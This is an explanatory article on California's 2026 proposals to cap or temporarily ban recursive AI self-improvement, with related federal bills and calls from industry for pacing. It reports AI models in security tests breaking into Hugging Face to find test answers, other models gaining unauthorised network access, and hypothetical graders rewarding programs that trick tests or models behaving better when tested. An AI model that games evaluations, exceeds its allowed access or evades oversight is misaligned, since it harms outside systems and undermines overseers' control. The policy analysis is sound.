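# California's November 2026 proposal to cap recursive self-improvement in AI development

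## What California recommended in November 2026

On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report from the state's Government Operations Agency on how to regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. One of the agency's recommendations is that California have the power to cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then build better ones. AI companies already use their models to do part of the work of making new ones. Newsom's office warns that without checks on this trend, people could lose track of how AI is developing and lose control of it. The recommendation is only advice, and California has no such cap in force.

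### The wording of the recommendation

The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), makes the recommendation in two sentences. It calls for "power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (RSI)" to lower the risk of catastrophic harm and to bring the dangers of unchecked AI into view. It defines RSI as a model being able to "design its own successor without human input".

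If "without human input" is read literally, a company where researchers choose the direction and models write the code is not engaged in RSI, because people still contribute to every new model. A cap would therefore not apply to it. A company could also keep one person in the process solely to avoid the cap. However, the power would cover "development" as well as "use", which suggests that the state could limit work towards a system capable of RSI before anyone has one. These two sentences specify no numerical limit, no agency to set one and no penalty for exceeding it.

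Accounts of the report itself describe a broader target. *Newsom: Call a Special Session on AI Safety*, a web page by AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign for an immediate cap, describes a standby authority over automated AI research and development. This means AI doing the work of building AI, such as writing code and running experiments, with any degree of human direction. The campaign says the state could use the authority once such work creates a material risk of catastrophe. It also quotes a sentence it dislikes from the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

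Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), reprinted from a story by Khari Johnson of the news organisation CalMatters, likewise lists government limits on "the use of AI to design AI" among the recommendations. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, went further, joking on the day of release that the state was "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT" on page six. A ban is hard to reconcile with the sentence that the campaign quotes. The recommendation is better read as a power held in reserve, because that reading rests on the report's own words and comes from people who would have preferred something stronger.

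Bullock's comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of praise for the report that Newsom's office published a day later. The same page says, more loosely, that the recommendations would "limit the most alarming forms of AI development". That is a press office's summary and would be a poor guide to what a law might restrict. The difference between RSI and automated AI research matters more. A cap on systems that design their successors with no human input might affect nobody for some time, while a cap on automated research would affect work that AI companies do every day. The governor's office treats the two as separate, since it also calls for "transparency into automated AI R&D and RSI" in its announcement.

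### How one model helps to build the next

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. In the first stage of training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the network, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce its errors. Later, the developer gives the model tasks, such as programming problems or typical user requests, scores its attempts, and adjusts the values to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

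All of this takes compute, the calculations that specialised chips in data centres perform. Engineers measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in chip-hours. The training run that produces a finished model uses only part of a company's compute. Researchers use more of it on small experiments to find out which data, network designs and training methods are worth trying at full scale. Running finished models for customers or company staff uses another part.

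Use by the company's own staff is called internal deployment, and it can begin well before a public release or happen without one. An engineer might ask the model to rewrite part of the training software. A model working as an agent, which carries out many steps with tools and little supervision, can start an experiment, read the results and propose the next one. Models can also write practice problems for their successor and grade its answers. Once trained, the successor takes over these jobs. If it does them better, the next model may arrive sooner or be stronger, and the process can reinforce itself.

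The amount of human involvement in this process varies. Staff at one laboratory may read every change a model makes to the code, while staff at another may let the model choose what to try and look only at the outcome. RSI, as the state defines it, is the extreme case in which nobody contributes to the design. A company can work in any of these ways without selling anything or showing it to the public, so a rule that applied only at a model's release would miss them.

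California already has a legal category for the companies concerned. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Newsom signed in 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that much work, and 20,000 such chips would need about 58 days. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to a California Assembly committee analysis of the bill, legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million to answer opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.

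Neither threshold was made for self-improvement, and each leaves a gap. The 10²⁶ figure measures the compute that went into a model, but leaves out the large amount a company uses when it runs thousands of copies of that model as researchers. Under the revenue test, a laboratory with rich investors and few customers could do advanced research and still fall below $500 million. The November report seems to address this second problem. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, agreed in the governor's collection that heavy investment in AI research should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

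### How the report came about

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill. He objected in his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a working group of researchers, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. SB 53 built on the group's recommendations.

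A series of incidents in 2026 reopened the question. On September 18, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, whose preamble refers to apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and to AI agents that defeated their makers' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It also notes that people in the AI industry, including company leaders, had called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work and oversight can keep up.

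The order gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise on changes to state law and listed four matters that it had to cover:

- whether large frontier developers should have to host independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that assess AI models for safety risks, inside their laboratories;
- whether such bodies should have to check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file;
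- whether the state should require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside tests that it works;
- whether the list of incidents that companies must report should include more cases of lost control over a model.

The kill switch had been proposed before. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The order does not mention recursive self-improvement. Its list was a minimum ("including at least the following"), so the agency could add to it, and it added the cap within two months. This may be why Bullock, who called the report excellent, had not expected it to include the cap.

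Four outside experts advised the agency. Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, used to advise the United States AI Safety Institute. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins works on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI. Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, was the first White House Chief Digital Officer. The agency also consulted the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which already receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Newsom's office presents the report as the agency's work, done in consultation with the experts and Cal OES, though press accounts tend to credit the recommendations to the experts.

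### The other recommendations

The cap is part of a larger plan in which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. In an emergency, officials could order a dangerous model shut down immediately.

Some of the smaller recommendations bear more directly on self-improvement. Developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Lost Coast Outpost, and a regulator could hardly limit that activity without knowing its scale. AVERI's comments indicate that the report also makes monitoring steps towards RSI the first priority for independent verification organizations. These measures would give the state figures, and outsiders to check them, before it had to decide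 on any limit. Waiting for this information fits the agency's advice against an immediate cap, but it also carries the risk, raised by AI Special Session, that it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear.

Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days. The agency wants California to license the verification organizations, with the power to revoke the license of any that lacks independence or technical skill. It suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies rather than letting companies choose their own. Bullock noted that the report leaves some of these design questions to the legislature, including who selects and pays the evaluators.

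### What has to happen before a cap exists

So far California has only a recommendation, which doesn't require companies to do anything. To create a legal power to cap recursive self-improvement, both houses of the legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it. The statute would need to name an agency and say when it may act. A cap would be in force only once that agency issued a rule or order setting a limit, and companies could carry on as before until then. News coverage of the November report often conflates these stages, so a headline about California "capping" self-improving AI may refer to any of them.

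A legislature could also skip a stage by writing the limit into the statute. Two proposals announced on December 7, the day the new legislature opened, seem to do so. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Becker's bill would limit the share of compute that the largest laboratories may use for RSI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that another package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

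Newsom is unlikely to decide on either of them. Under the state constitution, no committee may hear a bill in a regular session until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three quarters of the house votes to waive the wait. Without a waiver, a bill introduced on December 7 could not be heard until January 7, 2027, three days after Newsom's term ends. An ordinary statute passed in 2027 would take effect at the start of 2028, while an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote, can take effect at once. The 31-day wait does not apply in a special session, which the governor can call at any time, and both AVERI and the AI Special Session campaign asked Newsom to call one. Newsom also asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges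 January Action* (2026) reports.

Barring anything unusual, the decision will fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. In a statement that Newsom's office published on November 19, Becerra called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly with the legislature in January. He said he wants the law to include robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He did not list the cap on recursive self-improvement, but he left room to add it by promising to "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to".

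## The case for a cap that the state can adjust

Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act is closer to the November report than the other proposal that California senators announced on December 7, because it would put a state agency in charge of the limits. The bill's sponsors, meaning the outside officials and groups that promote it, are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In a video announcement dated December 4, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, Becker promises safeguards against "rapidly escalating AI capabilities". CBS News called the bill's limits "speed limits" in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

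### Why supporters want the power to slow AI research

The supporters' argument, including the assumptions behind it, is that AI does more and more of the work of building AI, so new generations of models arrive faster. In their view, the people who check models for dangerous behaviour do not speed up to match, so they have less time for each model and miss more. A flaw they miss can pass to later models, because each model helps to make the next. They conclude that a body outside the companies must be able to slow them all, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors.

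Companies are already using AI more in AI research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the research firm Guidelight AI Standards, appeared with Becker and Bonta at the bill's launch. He described how companies use AI to train new AI, and said that this speeds up both the technology and its dangers. The claim that new generations of AI will keep arriving faster is a forecast. A company can hand most of its programming to models and still have to wait for chips, or for a training run that takes weeks.

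Some direct evidence suggests that checking already lags behind building. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", as Common Dreams reported. (Alignment is the work of making a model's behaviour match what people intend.) Altman was describing the present, but the supporters' argument depends on the gap growing. It may not grow, because models can also help with checking. They can read records of what other models did, or invent new tests, much faster than people can. If checking speeds up as much as building, there is less reason to slow development. But a reviewer who relies on AI for checking has to trust that AI, which may share the faults of the model under review.

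Supporters have the least evidence for their claim that flaws pass from one model to the next, although it is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose a model grades its successor's attempts at programming problems and gives full marks to programs that trick the automatic tests without doing the job. Training then makes the successor more likely to write such programs, and when it becomes the grader, it may be no better at spotting them. Developers can prevent this by checking a sample of the grades or by using problems whose answers they already know. None of the incidents that prompted California's proposals shows a flaw passing from model to model, so for now this claim is also a forecast.

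The conclusion that an outside authority should be able to slow the process is a political judgement. Bonta said that California has a particular responsibility to lead because the industry is based there, and that he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to act. Focal News reported that Leonie Kessler, a policy director at the Secure AI Project, warned that runaway self-improvement could lead to large-scale cyberattacks, including on government. Someone could accept all this and still prefer another remedy, such as a rule that no model may start work on its successor until it has passed certain tests, however long that takes.

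### What the bill would limit

The bill's central measure is a compute-share cap, a limit on the fraction of a developer's computing work that may go to self-improvement. Early reports do not give the percentage, but if it were 20%, a developer with a million chip-hours a day could use 200,000 of them for self-improvement. If the developer doubled its supply of chips, it could use 400,000 and still comply. A fixed share therefore allows the amount of self-improvement to grow with the developer's total computing work. To keep it at 200,000 chip-hours, the state would have to lower the cap to 10%. Growth in a developer's customer business would also leave more room for self-improvement, because serving customers adds to the total.

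The effect of a percentage cap depends on what it covers. A 20% cap that covered only running models as researchers might change very little, while one that also covered their experiments and the training run for the successor model could force a company to reorganise its whole research programme.

The second limit is a waiting period before companies could use a new model internally to train others, Focal News reports. A day later, the same newsroom described a wider power in The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The state could delay the internal deployment of new frontier models, which would stop a company's staff from using a new model for anything. That would be simpler to check, since nobody would have to work out which jobs contribute to a successor. But it would also prevent the company from using the new model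 for safety research and to defend its own computers.

Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much compute goes to safety work and how much to making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers to Consider Legislation to Put Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers only this part of the bill, which it calls the Frontier AI Safety Act. It quotes Becker as saying, "We need to make sure AI is safe, make sure it's interpretable." An interpretable model is one whose behaviour people can explain by examining its inner workings. Disclosure alone would not make models interpretable, since a company can spend a lot on safety research and learn little. But the reports would give the state a baseline, so that it would not have to guess what percentage to choose for the cap.

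### Whether the limits would apply from the start

The two Focal articles disagree about when the limits would begin. The one from December 7 describes a cap and a waiting period that companies would simply face, with Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, reviewing and adjusting both every quarter. In the December 8 article, the office could step in after a finding that AI was advancing at a pace that could threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. It could then:

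- cap the amount of research that goes into frontier models;
- curb the automation of AI research;
- make companies spend a set share of their compute on reducing risks;
- hold new models back from internal use for a time.

If the December 7 article is right, developers would have to comply with the limits from the day the law took effect. If the December 8 article is right, they would only have to publish reports at first, and the bill would create a reserve power much like the one in the November report.

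Only the bill's wording can settle the question, and neither article quotes it. The later article gives more detail about the office's powers, and its version fits the November report's advice against an immediate cap. But the earlier one describes a quarterly review of two particular limits, which a reporter is unlikely to have made up. Both could be partly right if Cal OES had to make a finding before it set any limits and then had to review them each quarter. It is also unclear who would make the finding. The December 8 article attributes it to "lawmakers", although an agency would normally do this. A vote of the legislature could take months.

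### Who would have to comply

Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but did not name them. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a legislative hearing in August, gives Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as examples of leading developers. Those four would be obvious candidates, but the fifth is harder to guess.

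"Moving fastest" is not a legal category, and the state could rank companies by compute owned, research spending or their models' test scores, each of which might produce a different list. Any list of five also leaves out the sixth company, which could do the same research without limits until it overtook one of the others. SB 53's thresholds for training compute and revenue would avoid a ranking, but they might cover more or fewer than five companies. Becker also said the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided.

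### How much a waiting period would slow development

To see how much a wait could slow development, suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days, or about 3.0 a year, and each generation has to exist before work on the next can start. Now suppose each new model must wait 75 days before it may help build its successor. This is the midpoint of the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested for a national law. The interval grows to 195 days, and the company produces about 1.9 generations a year, a reduction of 38%.

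This overstates the effect, because work on the next model would continue during the wait. The company's researchers and its previous model, whose own waiting period has already ended, could prepare data, run small experiments and fix faults in the training software. Any time this work saves on the next model reduces the net delay by the same amount.

| | Days between generations | Generations a year |
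|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | 120 | 3.0 |
| 75-day wait, no work in parallel | 195 | 1.9 |
| 75-day wait, parallel work saves 30 days | 165 | 2.2 |
| 75-day wait, parallel work saves 60 days | 135 | 2.7 |

How much time a company can save this way depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. If the two are about equally good, the old model can do nearly everything the new one would have done during the wait, so the company loses little time. It loses much more if the new model is far better. A waiting period would therefore slow development most in the situation that worries the bill's supporters, where each model is much better at research than the last.

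A fixed wait also matters more as research gets faster. If automation cut the 120 days to 40, a company with no restrictions would produce about 9.1 generations a year, while one that waited 75 days each time and did no work during the wait would produce about 3.2. Even if research took no time, the second company could not exceed 4.9. The number of generations is only a rough measure of progress, though, because a company that has to release models into research less often might make each one a bigger advance.

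The extra time reduces risk only if somebody uses it to examine the model. Neither Focal article mentions a test that a model would have to pass before the wait ends. A company might do its usual checks in the first two weeks and do no more in the other 61 days.

### Why the limits would be adjustable

Legislation is slow compared with these intervals. If Becker's bill passed in 2027 as an ordinary statute, it would take effect about 390 days after its introduction. At one generation every 120 days, three generations would appear in that time, and a percentage that seemed sensible in December 2026 could by then be far too loose or needlessly strict. This is a strong argument for letting an agency set the numbers. A quarterly review, about every 91 days, would be frequent enough for generations 120 days apart, but if the interval fell to 40 days, two generations could pass between reviews.

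Cal OES already has some of the connections the job would need. It handles incident reports and, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes, houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state's work on cyber threats. But judging whether AI research is accelerating dangerously is different from responding to an emergency, so the office would need staff who could read a developer's compute accounts and tell whether a jump in research speed was real.

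The office could raise or lower an adjustable cap, so companies that plan data centres years ahead would not know how they could use them, and would have a reason to lobby the office every three months. A future governor who disliked the cap could also have the office raise it until it had no effect, without asking the legislature to repeal it.

### What the 2026 incidents support

California's proposals followed a series of incidents in which models left their developers' test environments. In the best documented incident, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, one of which it had already released to the public. It had weakened or switched off their usual safety restrictions. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between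 July 9 and July 13, according to the Assembly committee's paper. It took several days to detect the intrusion.

After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A mistake in setting up the test environment had left the models connected to the internet. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News. Bonta, whose office sued OpenAI in November, has drawn attention to that number.

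The governor's office links these events to self-improvement. In its November announcement, as Newsroom America reports, the office mentions dozens of escapes alongside growing concern about companies using AI to create new AI in a self-sustaining loop, and warns that dangerous incidents could become more frequent. This warning is a prediction about what automated research might cause. In the cases the Assembly committee describes, the models were taking security tests, not building successors.

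Neither of the bill's main limits, the compute-share cap and the waiting period, would have prevented the July break-in. The cap restricts how much research a company does with AI, so a company well below it could still run the same test in the same faulty environment. Developers would do much of their testing during the waiting period, so a longer wait could mean more time in the kind of environment that failed. Stronger isolation, live monitoring and an alarm that reached OpenAI's staff on the first day would all have addressed the problem more directly.

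Members of Congress responded to the incidents with proposals of that kind. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey such orders. Common Dreams reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a separate bill in September for federal guidelines on the safe use of AI agents.

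The incidents lend some support to one step in the supporters' argument, the claim that oversight has fallen behind. Anthropic found its three cases only when another company's trouble prompted it to look. If developers can overlook a break-in at another organisation, they could also overlook something subtler, such as a research agent that alters its successor's training data. Such an agent needs access to the company's code and chips, so losing control of it could do lasting harm. Better containment would also reduce that danger, without limiting how much research the models carry out.

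The case for a cap would be stronger if a developer had used a new model to help build its successor before finishing the safety checks, and a fault had then appeared in both models. It would also help to know whether developers now spend less time checking each model than they did a few generations ago. The bill's monthly reports would cover compute, but early accounts of them do not mention time spent on safety checks.

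## The case for a temporary ban

A cap would slow self-improvement but let it continue. Two other California politicians, State Senator Jerry McNerney and US Representative Ro Khanna, want it to stop temporarily. The difference matters most if a loss of control over AI could be irreversible. If a cap halved the speed of research, a dangerous system that would have arrived in two years would arrive in four, even if nobody had learned to control it by then. A ban that lasted until safeguards existed would not have this weakness.

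### McNerney's moratorium

McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, introduced his bill on December 7, the day Becker presented his plan for a cap. McNerney's bill would temporarily ban the development of RSI technology, according to The San Francisco Focal, which describes RSI as AI that improves itself without human intervention. That definition is close to the governor's and leaves the same doubt about whether it covers companies whose staff still direct the research.

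Early reports do not give the length of the pause, the companies it would cover or what would end it. A pause with a fixed end date is predictable, but it would expire even if nobody had built safeguards. For example, a one-year pause passed as an ordinary statute in 2027 would cover 2028 and then lapse. A pause that ends when developers meet a condition avoids this problem, but it could last for decades if they do not meet it.

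Which companies the law covers matters more for a ban than for a cap. An exempt laboratory could do more self-improvement than its competitors under a cap, but under a ban it would be the only one doing any. If McNerney's bill used SB 53's revenue test, a well-funded laboratory with few customers could be exempt.

The moratorium is part of a larger package. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), an early version of the station's report, credits one lawmaker with a plan that also includes stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI. That lawmaker is probably McNerney, since the moratorium is his. The station later changed the wording to "lawmakers", so some of these measures may belong to Becker's bill.

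Sen. Jerry McNerney's companion measure would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators established under an earlier law. That law is probably SB 813, which McNerney wrote and Newsom signed in 2026. It creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, McNerney's office announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. McNerney said at the time that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

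Continuous oversight would go further than an assessment, which examines a model at one point in time. Evaluators would follow the work while a company trained a model or let its agents run experiments. It is unclear whether they could stop an experiment or only report it. A model designing its successor would still be RSI with evaluators watching, because they would contribute nothing to the design. But they could notice if a company broke the moratorium and keep watching after it ended.

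### The federal bills

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would impose a similar ban across the United States. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC. It would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human direction. A model could break the second rule without becoming more capable, for instance by altering the settings that confine it to a test computer.

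The ban would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. Companies would still need permission after the government had written its rules, so the ban would become a licensing system.

A new federal agency would run that system, concentrating on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license the training and deployment of models and regulate the advanced chips laboratories use. Independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to the agency. The bill also calls for the administration to seek enforceable international agreements and to use export controls to deter China and other rivals from building dangerous AI. These measures partly address the worry that a ban in one country would only give another the lead.

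Employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. Stan does not mention a criminal penalty for self-improvement research itself, so a researcher who ran a forbidden experiment with every safeguard on might commit no crime, unless the bill counts use inside a company as deployment.

Khanna said he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, rather than on requests from AI executives. He had not yet introduced it on September 29, when Stan and Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported his plans.

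Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposes a permanent ban with a different target. His bill, unveiled on September 23, would outlaw artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

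Sanders would thus ban superintelligence itself, while McNerney and Khanna would ban a way of reaching it. Under a ban on superintelligence alone, a company could hand all its research to models as long as they did not build a superintelligent system, but it would break the law if it built one through human research alone. Developers cannot be sure what a model can do until they have trained and tested it, so they might also break such a ban before they knew it. A ban on self-improvement would apply earlier, while the research was still under way.

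Congress has passed neither federal bill. Its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and unfinished bills expire with it, so Khanna and Sanders would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. McNerney's bill is at the start of the legislative process in Sacramento.

### Why a ban might work better than a cap

With a ban, the state does not have to choose a percentage. Nobody has shown that self-improvement is safe at 10% of a company's compute and dangerous at 20%, so any figure in a law like Becker's would be partly a guess. A ban is easier to defend while nobody knows where the danger begins, though it also needs a justification, since it gives up whatever good a small amount of self-improvement might do. A ban would also keep self-improvement from increasing as a company grows, which a fixed percentage would allow.

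Regulators would not have to adjust a ban for each new generation of models, though they would still need to follow the technology, because companies may find methods of self-improvement that the law's drafters did not foresee. More importantly, if an agency is slow to tighten a cap, research continues at a level that may be unsafe. Under a ban, companies have to wait until the agency lifts it, which gives them a reason to produce evidence of safety themselves. Drug makers similarly pay for clinical trials because they cannot sell a new drug without them.

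A ban also leaves less room to argue about small violations. Suppose a company with a million chip-hours a day uses 210,000 of them for self-improvement under a 20% cap. It could claim that 10,000 of those hours served customers, and the state would have to go through its accounts to prove otherwise. Under a ban, the company would be breaking the law even if the state accepted the claim.

Whistleblowers would also find it easier to report violations of a ban than of a cap. Under a ban, an employee who sees one forbidden experiment has seen a violation, whereas under a cap they would need to know the whole company's total. But this advantage depends on employees being able to recognise a forbidden experiment.

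### The risk of banning ordinary engineering

The main objection to a ban is that its scope depends on what counts as self-improvement. A broad definition would cover the routine programming that engineers at AI companies already give to models, since that work helps build the next model.

A hypothetical company uses a million chip-hours a day. Models use 150,000 of them to help engineers, who direct and review the work. Agents that choose and run their own experiments use another 30,000, although a person approves the final design of each new model. The table shows how a 20% cap and a ban would affect this company under three possible definitions.

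| What the law counts as self-improvement | Chip-hours covered | 20% cap | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI work that helps to build a new model | 180,000 | All may continue | All 180,000 must stop |
| Agents choosing and running experiments | 30,000 | All may continue | All 30,000 must stop |
| AI designing a new model with no human input | 0 | No effect | No effect |

The cap changes nothing under any of the definitions, while the ban stops between zero and 180,000 chip-hours of work, depending on the definition. A mistake in the definition could therefore do far more damage in a ban. The definition matters less under the cap partly because the cap is loose. If the cap were 2%, or 20,000 chip-hours, the company would have to cut back under both of the broader definitions.

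Supporters of a ban can reply that a cap also needs a definition, because nobody can calculate a share of compute without deciding what to count. This is true, but it does not reduce the harm a poorly defined ban would do.

A better answer is a narrow ban. Khanna's summary partly does this, because its rule on objectives and safety controls applies only to changes that models make on their own. If the ban on self-improvement had the same limit, changes that an engineer requested and checked would remain legal. His criminal penalties also avoid some of the difficulty, since it is easier to tell whether someone has disabled a kill switch than whether an experiment counts as self-improvement.

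A company could get around a narrow ban by having someone approve every step without reading it. McNerney's continuous oversight could help, because an outside evaluator might see whether the approval was genuine, so the two measures make more sense together than apart. Even so, a narrow ban would leave most of the work in the example untouched, and many people would expect a moratorium on self-improving AI to restrict much more.

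Supporters can also argue that an overly broad ban would do only temporary harm, since engineers can go back to using models when it ends, whereas losing control of an AI system may be permanent. This argument is weaker if the ban is unlikely to end.

### What evidence could end a moratorium

Khanna's first condition, that federal guardrails exist, is easy to check if it only means that the government has published rules. But the agency would have to establish that the safeguards work before it approved anything, and published rules do not show that.

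Other politicians have proposed an even vaguer test. In September, California State Senator Scott Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree to pace development "until safety research catches up", with independent checks on the agreement (Sen. Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). If a moratorium used those words, companies might declare within months that the research had caught up, and critics might never agree.

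Evaluators could get firmer evidence by trying to make the safeguards fail, giving research agents many opportunities to leave their test environment and counting the escapes. If 3,000 independent attempts produced none, evaluators could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. A company that ran 10,000 similar jobs a day could still have up to ten escapes daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, evaluators would need about three million attempts without an escape. The result would also mean little if the models recognised the tests and behaved better in them.

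Another test would address the fear that flaws pass from one model to the next. Researchers could deliberately train a fault into a small model, use that model to help build a successor, and ask a separate team to find any fault in the new model. Even if the team found the fault in 20 out of 20 trials, the true detection rate could be as low as 86%, at the same level of confidence.

This experiment is itself a form of self-improvement, so a moratorium could forbid the research needed to lift the ban. An exemption for small, closely supervised experiments would solve part of the problem. Regulators would still have to judge whether results from small models hold for the most capable ones, and companies might try to pass off ordinary development as safety research.

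A bipartisan bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would collect a different kind of evidence by tracking how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own. Representatives George Whitesides of California and Pat Harrigan of North Carolina introduced it. Whitesides's office notes in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that a laboratory's most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees. Monitoring could show when a moratorium was becoming more urgent, but not whether it was safe to end one, because a model's skill at research is little indication of whether people can control it.

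In California, SB 813's outside evaluators could judge the evidence. Before SB 813 became law, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced that he was working with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on third-party assessments to verify that AI systems met new standards. A moratorium bill could use the same approach by stating which tests a developer must pass and who decides whether it has passed. The legislature should settle this before the ban begins, because afterwards companies and their critics will argue for whichever test gives the answer they want.

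The bill should also specify what happens if the test results are inconclusive, which is likely with tests like these. If the moratorium has a fixed end date, companies could resume self-improvement without having shown that it is safe. If it lasts until they pass the tests, a temporary ban could become permanent without a vote.

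## The case for national pacing instead of a state cap

Many people who build frontier models agree that automated AI research may have to slow down, but they have asked the federal government, rather than California, to arrange it. They reason that a company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. California could help with competition between companies by restraining every company within its reach, but it can do little about competition between countries because a state cannot negotiate with China or control chip exports.

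### What the employees of AI companies asked for

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signers later reached 1,324. Software developer and blogger Simon Willison lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among them.

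The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later if necessary. The blogger thezvi, who endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the signers were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Someone could sign the letter and also support California's reserve power, since a state regulator would need many of the same tools.

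Six weeks later Pachocki went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

### Amodei's plan for a federal law

In September, Amodei also called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second is that the July break-in at Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

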